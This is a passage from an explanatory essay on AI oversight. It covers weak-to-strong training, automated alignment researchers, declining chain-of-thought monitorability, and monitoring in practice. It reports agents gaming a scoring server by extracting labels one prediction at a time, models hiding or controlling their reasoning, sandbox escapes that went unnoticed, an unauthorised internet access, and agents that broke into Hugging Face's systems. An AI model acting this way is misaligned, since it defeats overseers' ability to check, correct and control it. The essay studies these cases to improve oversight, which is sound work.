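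| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student, same teacher | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even at very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls | Large gain |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | No gain |

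The last column refers to a version of nested oversight in which the weakest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which then labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models, accuracy on chess kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. Small steps helped in chess because the gap between the weakest model and the largest was too wide. In reward modelling, PGR was low even across small gaps, so something other than the size of the gap must have held the students back.

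That weak result matters most for oversight, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student on the conversations without ratings. When they also stopped training at the best point, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, but they needed the correct labels to find that point.

On the language benchmarks, a small change to the training had a much larger effect. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label. The researchers added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The change made results slightly worse when the gap between teacher and student was small. It also relies on the student's confident answers usually being right, which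 is plausible for film reviews and simple science questions but less so for a subject the student has misunderstood.

### Correcting the teacher or copying it

A student model can outperform the weaker teacher that labels its training data if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, but it may copy mistakes that do. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 20% of them wrong. If its mistakes follow no pattern, the student cannot learn to predict them, and the rule that best fits the labels is the correct one, so the student could end up right nearly every time. But if the mistakes are all sarcastic reviews that the teacher took literally, a student that recognises sarcasm can learn to label those reviews by their literal meaning. It would then match every label and be wrong as often as its teacher.

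The students in the OpenAI experiments must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes, because they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Larger students had more capacity to copy the teacher's mistakes, but they copied fewer of them than smaller students did.

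*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses when a student ends up copying its teacher in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that predicts a number by giving each of p input features a weight. The teacher's weights mix real signal with noise from its own limited data, and the student learns from m examples that the teacher has labelled. If m is at least p, the labels determine every weight, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. If m is smaller, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the student picks the one with the smallest overall magnitude. It then keeps only part of what the teacher learned, favouring the directions in which the inputs vary most. The student predicts better than the teacher when the discarded part is mostly noise, but with too few labels it may lose too much of the signal.

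They found much the same when the student had more features than the teacher. Limiting the number of labels or the student's size can filter out the teacher's errors, but a large enough student with enough labels reproduces the teacher exactly. There is some evidence that real language models behave like this. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the two models differed widely in capacity.

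Pre-training also has to put the student within reach of the right answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for another simple model that a student starting from random settings learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. For a student that starts close enough to the truth, they derived an upper limit on its average error after T training steps. Leaving out a term that vanishes for large models, it is

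$$c^{T} D_0 + (1 - c^{T})\,D_\infty, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here c is slightly below 1, so the limit moves from a starting value D₀ towards a floor D_∞. The first part of the floor comes from random noise in training, and smaller steps (a lower δ) reduce it. The second part comes from the teacher's systematic bias, φ. More training cannot remove this part, but halving φ cuts it to a quarter. The constant μ describes how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth, and G describes how noisy each step is.

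Yao and colleagues then trained students from 471 pre-training checkpoints of two language models with about 7 billion parameters, using teachers with about 1 billion. Students began to beat their teachers only after the earliest checkpoints, and their accuracy then levelled off, as the formula suggests. In simulations, training a student for too long slowly brought its error back towards the teacher's, so in practice the error floor may be temporary.

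### What a wider gap does

The gap between teacher and student can widen because the student gets stronger or because the teacher gets weaker. When the teacher gets weaker, the student learns from worse labels and also corrects a smaller share of the mistakes in them. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that in simple networks, under favourable conditions, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's error. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 produces a student with an error of 0.01, which is 90% lower, while a teacher with an error of 0.5 produces a student with an error of 0.25, which is only 50% lower.

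When the overseers are human, the teacher stays about the same while the student gets stronger. The floor in Yao and colleagues' formula depends on the teacher's bias, so a stronger student would eventually stop benefiting from its extra ability. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and its students level off at 75%. If correct labels would have brought a student to 80%, its PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A later student that could have reached 95% would still level off at 75%, so its PGR would be 15/35, or about 0.43, and more of its ability would go unused.

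The chess results resemble this pattern, but the language benchmarks contradict it, since PGR rose with the student's size. This is probably because the outcome depends on both how many mistakes the teacher makes and which mistakes the student can learn. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* predicts a larger gain when teacher and student represent the data less similarly, and very different models may also be less able to imitate each other's mistakes.

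*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the gain can vanish if some group of cases is much rarer in the student's data than in the teacher's.

Strong models may copy human mistakes more readily than they copy a weaker model's. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, because they learn from human text. GPT-4's pre-training did not teach it to predict a much smaller model's mistakes, so the experiments may understate how likely copying will be. The risk of copying would depend on a model's absolute capability, since a model can copy its overseers' mistakes only once it can predict them.

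The experiments may also be too optimistic because text on the internet already contains human-level answers to most of the test questions, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in the training data and could be harder to draw out. In one small but encouraging test, a stronger model that had learned only from unlabelled images was trained on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier, and still did much better than AlexNet.

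In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), language models learned from a teacher model's predictions during pre-training. Smaller teachers still helped students with unfamiliar text and later tasks, but every smaller teacher made the largest student (8 billion parameters) worse on text like the training data.

### Agents that search for better methods

Researchers can score weak-to-strong methods automatically, so they can also have AI agents search for better ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters on labels from a teacher with 0.5 billion. The student's main task was to pick the better of two chat replies, which is similar to the reward modelling on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking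 inside the model or reweighting the data. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked. They also searched for whatever scored best on the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how good their method is. On tasks not used in the search, the best method still scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in code.

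Several of the methods depended heavily on the student's own knowledge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe one with a PGR of 0.93. Without using labels, it first searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that behaved like a signal of truth. It then gave more weight to the weak labels that agreed with this signal. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that did not depend on the order of the two replies.

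This dependence may explain why the agents' work did not carry over to a much larger model. Wen and colleagues tried one method, which estimates which weak labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. It had scored 0.78 in the original setting, and they tested it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels, so the gain was only half a percentage point, which could have been noise. The researchers suspected their way of asking for those preferences was too simple, and a single attempt cannot show that such methods fail at scale.

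The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time. If the score rose, the new label was right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Some of the tricks in mathematics and code worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, so a harder test set would not have exposed them. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

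### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job. Each team of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train one bad behaviour out of a small open model. The ten behaviours included deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

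The design made the score harder to game than before. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closed, then combined the k shares with a geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_k\right)^{1/k}$$

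A method that closes 40% of the distance on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4. One that closes 90%, 30% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores 0, so an agent gains nothing by doing well on one benchmark if it makes no progress on another. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

When the agents had several benchmarks to work with, the top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had worked on. When another AI model improvised conversations to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

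To provide a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed a check for lost capabilities, a problem that a round of revision might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of about 2 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between agents and researchers.

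The check for lost capabilities could miss sizable losses. It rejected a method only if the loss was too large to be chance, which with so few questions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

In an experiment closer to the case of a weaker overseer, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so the result supports taking small steps but does not show how a wide gap would affect the method.

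Cheating was rare in the main experiments, occurring in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 became a winning method, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research that only people can judge

In both studies, software scored the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is about work that software can't score. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others. An example from alignment research is judging whether an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals anything about a much larger one.

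In one plan, each generation of AI agents studies whether the next is safe, and an overall assessment combines the findings. Even if every study is sound, the assessment can be badly wrong. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and misleads every study, the chance that all ten miss the danger is at least 5%. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

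People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

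Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind. Anthropic suggests finding weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects and using them to train agents to judge fuzzier work. Success would be hard to check, because calculating PGR requires correct labels and nobody has any for this research. A method would have to succeed on tasks with known answers and then transfer to tasks without them. The agents' methods transferred well to mathematics, less well to code and not detectably to a production model.

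In these studies, a reliable score guided a search through hundreds of methods and allowed the researchers to recognise tricks they had not foreseen. If fallible reviewers supplied the score instead, the search would favour whatever they wrongly approved, as training against a weak judge does, and there would be no correct labels to expose the errors. More capable agents would search more thoroughly, which would increase both the benefit of a reliable score and the danger of a flawed one.

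Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study the problem while answers are still available. Agents could work on research questions that people settled after the agents' training data ends, so that only the researchers know the outcome. Researchers could also use sandwiching, with research as the task. Both would measure how often convincing research is wrong, but only for questions that people can already answer.

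## What AI companies and evaluators see in practice

The agents that searched for better training methods had a score based on correct labels. AI companies have no such labels for most of the work their models now do, such as writing code and running experiments. The companies instead rely on monitors, which are AI models that read what another model is doing and step in if it looks wrong. A monitor can act as the overseer by blocking an action itself, or as an assistant by alerting a person who then decides. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically use one frontier model to monitor another, so the monitors improve along with the models they watch.

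### Why visible reasoning helps an overseer

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Suppose a model asked to repair a program changes one of the program's tests instead. The change might be a legitimate correction, but if the model has just written that the repair is too hard and that a different test would make the program appear to work, a monitor that reads this reasoning can tell that it isn't. The monitor doesn't need to know how to repair the program, so one much weaker than the model could catch this.

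OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. Training does not penalise what the model writes there, so the model is under little pressure to hide anything. Training also favours reasoning that leads to good answers, so the chain of thought should contain steps that affect the result. It is closer to working notes than to the persuasive arguments a debate judge reads.

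A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight only while the model needs to write it and does so honestly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. In October 2025, frontier models scored well on both. These ratings describe models' default behaviour, and the paper warns that a deliberately evasive model would need a different test.

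### Stronger monitors and stronger models

OpenAI's December 2025 study used 24 test environments. In some, researchers changed something in the model's situation, and the monitor had to work out why the model's behaviour changed. Others had only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI plotted the results using a score called G-mean², which in its standard form is

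$$\text{G-mean}^2 = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI tested how a monitor's own ability affects its performance by having many monitors read the output of one model, GPT-5 Thinking. More capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. When monitors oversaw a different model, extra reasoning helped them more if they could read that model's chain of thought than if they saw only its actions and answers. This may help explain the nearly flat line for overseers in Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game, where the overseer had to find a flaw in a program.

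Greater capability in the overseen model had mixed effects on monitoring. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, but larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pre-training compute and found that, at equal capability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model requires more computing power and perhaps sacrifices a little capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model did not fit the trend.

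OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline. At the end of 2025, then, more capable models did not seem to be automatically harder to oversee. How hard they were to oversee depended on how much of their capability came from written reasoning.

### The decline during 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at changing their chains of thought on request. Larger models were somewhat better, but further training after pre-training made models worse at this. The finding was reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot hide things from a monitor that reads it.

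OpenAI's later results were less reassuring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that when reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. When Astra misbehaved in tests, its reasoning also contained less evidence of it than earlier models' reasoning did. In November, Astra's successor was even harder to monitor in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

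Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity fell, meaning that they became less uncertain when predicting the next token. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning.

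Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so the same progress may also make models harder to monitor. This limit on oversight would depend on the overseen model's absolute capability, because even an excellent monitor cannot read reasoning that the model never wrote.

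The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies before their release, found a similar decline. In May 2026, a report based on 25 expert interviews led it to warn that oversight could degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The table combines two of the institute's results, as the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026) reported them, with OpenAI's figures on control.

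| Measure | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Below 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (the newest model tested) |
| Requests to modify its own reasoning that the model carried out | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

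A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do. In this test, researchers told the models to try to escape, and the monitor saw only their actions. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. With those included, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. Researchers had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do when asked, not how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

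Some findings were more encouraging. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, and models had trouble keeping specified content out of their reasoning when it ran to tens of thousands of words. Long, difficult misbehaviour therefore remains easier to detect than the short, simple kind. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

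### Whether developers could reverse the decline

Developers may be able to recover some of what they have lost. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning C and its output Y:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, H(Y) is 1 bit. Reasoning that always reveals the answer provides the full bit. Reasoning that lets a reader predict either answer with 90% reliability provides about 0.53 bits, and irrelevant reasoning provides none.

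The extra training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. This is good evidence that capability isn't the only cause of falling monitorability. But the three models had lost monitorability through known flaws in their training, and the method might do less for a model that has little need to write its reasoning down.

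Architecture may be another choice open to developers. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each token, which may make them more capable but less transparent. The Stack reported in September that OpenAI said it was confident architecture had not caused Astra's decline. Two months later, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Both could be true if Astra's changes were of a different kind, but the cause of its decline remains uncertain.

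The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI had no promising alternative if visible reasoning stopped being useful. OpenAI's expanded system does check more than visible reasoning. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, simple detectors first scan a model's internal activity, other models then review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the whole record before a person steps in. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors worked better on larger models, so scanning internal activity might hold up better than monitoring visible reasoning as models become more capable.

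### AI reviewers for AI-written code

Code review gives a different view of oversight in practice because developers see the reviewer's comments and decide whether to act on them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI built because AI was producing more code than people could check thoroughly. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz reported that the tool reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), and the tool also reviewed more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

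These are good results for a tool in daily use. McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT could find more real bugs only by reporting more false ones, and developers soon ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. OpenAI therefore favoured precision (the share of comments that identify a real problem) over recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer finds). The reviewer also did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines.

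But the share of comments that developers act on barely measures recall, the fraction of real problems the reviewer finds. Suppose the reviewer makes 100 comments and developers fix a real problem after 53 of them. The share is 53% whether the code contained 60 problems or 600. For safety, the missed problems matter most, and a reviewer built for precision will not report some flaws it is unsure about.

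A rising share would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that newer reviewers make better comments or that developers have become used to accepting them. Trębacz warned of such over-reliance, and of models learning to game the checks. The reviewer and the code generator were parts of the same Codex model, so they may miss the same errors.

### Counting only the failures that someone notices

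Monitors have caught serious misbehaviour in practice. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, Business Today reports, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the new monitors on records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

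The September case shows that monitoring can work on a frontier model that nobody had told to misbehave. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it tested the new system. Neither case shows how many incidents the monitors missed, because ordinary use, unlike an experiment with planted errors, provides no complete list of incidents to check against.

Without one, even a fall in the number of alarms is ambiguous. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. Leaving false alarms aside,

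$$\text{alarms} = \text{cases of misbehaviour} \times \text{share detected}$$

A newer model may trigger fewer alarms because it misbehaves less or because monitors miss more of its misbehavior. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors detect 80% of the cases, producing 80 alarms. A newer model would produce 40 alarms if it misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or if it misbehaved 100 times and monitors detected only 40%. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests, which supports the first explanation. However, monitorability fell over the same period, so the number of alarms alone cannot rule out the second.

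Tests with known answers avoid this problem, but models increasingly recognise them, so a model's behaviour in such a test may not match its behaviour in real use. ifeng Tech reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Differences between model generations can also have many causes. A new model may differ from the last in size, architecture, training data and reinforcement learning, and the company may have replaced its monitors and safeguards too. OpenAI's family of models trained at different scales gives better evidence about cause and effect, but it included only models that OpenAI could afford to train for an experiment.

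Most of the figures come from the companies whose models they describe. OpenAI has published results that reflect badly on its own models, which makes its reports more credible, but outsiders seldom see the underlying cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had more access than most outsiders. Its researchers saw an unredacted version of an Anthropic report for a review published in March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment of the agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

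This kind of access depends on cooperation. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them wrote in a public post, quoted by Understanding AI, that the only reason given was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the dispute could make employees more reluctant to tell outsiders about monitoring failures.

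### Safe because of oversight, or because of limited ability

A period without catastrophe might mean that oversight works, that the models do not try to cause harm, or that they could not succeed if they tried. Anthropic tries to weigh all three possibilities in its published assessments. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

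A low rating does not by itself show which of the three explanations matters most. If the main one is that the models could not succeed, the absence of disasters so far is poor evidence that oversight will cope with stronger models. A simplified calculation shows why:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{able, if it tries}) \times P(\text{oversight fails, if it is able})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 10%, 1% and 50%. The risk is then 0.05%, even though oversight would fail half the time it was needed. If a later model's chance of being able to cause the harm rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. To return the risk to 0.05%, oversight would have to fail only 1% of the time. The measurements from 2026 suggest that monitoring through visible reasoning is instead becoming less reliable.

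## What researchers on each side expect

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models whose work people could check, at least with effort or an answer key. Researchers who know the same evidence disagree about what will happen when models outperform every expert. Some expect each generation of models to help supervise the next. Others expect conditions to change so much as models reach roughly human level that earlier success will be a poor guide to later results.

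### Handing alignment research to AI

Leike argues that the tasks people can evaluate do not get harder as AI improves. If he is right, people may never be able to supervise a superintelligence directly. In July 2023, a new OpenAI team that Leike co-led set a more modest goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. People would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves and check its research. Many copies of that system would then work out how to align its successors.

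RLHF relies on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and the plan extends that assumption to research. Experimenters could test that extension by planting subtle errors in AI-written alignment research and measuring what share expert reviewers catch. If reviewers with AI help caught a smaller share with each new generation of models, that would be strong evidence against the plan.

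The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more qualified case in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith separated empirical research, such as testing whether a training method reduces deception, from conceptual research, such as deciding what that test reveals about a much stronger model. Reviewers can check empirical research much as they check other experimental science. Carlsmith hoped that AI agents could automate it first, and that the results would make later agents easier to trust with conceptual work. But the agents might sabotage the research, people might fail to evaluate it, or developers might leave too little time for it.

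AI agents have already had some success at research that software can score, which fits the first half of Carlsmith's sequence. The second half would look doubtful if agents kept improving at this kind of research while experts remained just as likely to approve conceptual work that later turned out to be wrong.

The time available depends partly on how long AI stays near human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. An AI that improved this fast at research would soon produce work that people could not check. But research involves many skills, and AI may pass people at some of them years before others.

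Google DeepMind calls its version of the strategy amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal as the judgement a person would reach if they understood all of a model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to think. AI assistance is meant to bring real overseers closer to that ideal, for example through debate. The paper also proposes a second line of defence, which includes monitoring, in case a model turns out to be misaligned anyway.

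Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep improving past human level, but that its capabilities will not jump far ahead without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If so, developers should see mild versions of each problem before severe ones. A large jump in capability from a small increase in inputs would count against this assumption. So would a method that passed every check on one generation of models and failed badly on the next.

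### Why Irving expects a sudden change

Irving also wants models to help supervise other models, but doubts that today's evidence will apply to more capable ones. In August 2026, after leaving UK AISI to co-found the alignment research organisation Resolution, Irving told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that models had behaved tolerably well in training environments where they were below human level in many ways. Irving added that once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, they may not know what they are rewarding, and the situation could change very suddenly.

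Irving thinks oversight could still work at that point. A model that already behaves well enough might steer its successors toward better behaviour, while one that is slightly worse might reward small tricks and produce successors that use larger ones. A perfectly good superintelligence could probably supervise the training of its weaker predecessors, perhaps even with today's algorithms. But developers have to use weaker models to supervise the training of stronger ones, and Irving says nobody knows whether that will succeed.

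This caution comes partly from work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in about 2022. Researchers had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its answers but would write racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much.

According to Irving, no current method definitely works at scale. Today's AI debates also differ from those superintelligent models would have. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, but models lose accuracy after a few exchanges. Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique provides almost all the benefit of debate may therefore not apply to much stronger models.

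The interviewer also raised Shah's argument that developers mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or a month at most, so the models should not learn to take over the world, which would take longer. Irving replied that a plan lasting several years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, including the task of writing the plan. A model good enough at correcting its own errors might link these tasks together.

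Resolution is looking for oversight protocols that would still work under the new conditions. It uses mathematical models and small experiments meant to reproduce problems expected with superintelligence, such as obfuscated arguments. Irving considers a proof that a protocol fails as valuable as a proof that it works, because it can give developers a reason to slow down or help them find a better protocol.

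Researchers could test Irving's expectation in one way using mathematics, because computers can check formal proofs. They could train a model until it was far better than its judges, then compare the judges' verdicts with the computer's, which the judges would not have seen. If the judges became less reliable only gradually, or not at all, that would be evidence against a sudden change, at least in mathematics. When the interviewer mentioned that models are already superhuman at some tasks and developers can still find and fix problems, Irving said he found this slightly encouraging, though less so than people at AI companies do.

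### The Go program that learned bad habits

The interviewer objected that people have trained superhuman Go programs without disaster. Irving answered that a program trained against an opponent of fixed, weak ability does go wrong. Training reinforces good moves, but also moves that win only because the weak opponent responds badly, so the program picks up bad habits and loses heavily to a strong opponent. Irving, a former 1-dan amateur, noticed the same effect after playing too many games against weaker people.

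The Go example shows why a fixed overseer is a problem, and Gao and colleagues' reward models failed in a similar way. But the example doesn't depend on the opponent playing at human level. A program could learn bad habits from a beginner or from a fixed superhuman opponent, as long as it had time to find that opponent's weaknesses. The example therefore supports the view that the overseer's ability sets the limit, which would be near human level only if the overseers were human.

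The analogy to Go is also imperfect. The rules of Go determine who won, however weak a player is, whereas a weak judge can reward the wrong side, so oversight could go wrong more easily. But the best Go programs learned by playing against copies of themselves, which improved as they did. Debate borrows this idea, so Go is one of the main reasons for optimism about AI assistance.

Self-play can fail too. According to Irving, one version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached an apparently superhuman rating against itself and its earlier versions, but a human then beat it easily. The developers fixed the problem, and the program then beat the human. They found the weakness only because someone outside the training process could still exploit it. People overseeing a superhuman AI researcher would have no stronger human expert to call on, although experiments and formal proofs could sometimes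 substitute for one.

This difference helps explain why Irving expects capabilities to keep improving even if alignment does not. If a training mistake makes a model weak, people notice that it isn't useful and fix it. If a mistake makes a capable model dangerous, they may not get another chance. Irving gave the example of both kinds of mistake happening 20% of the time. Developers who could try again would need an average of 1.25 attempts for each successful generation. If they could not try again, their chance of getting through five generations safely would be

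$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

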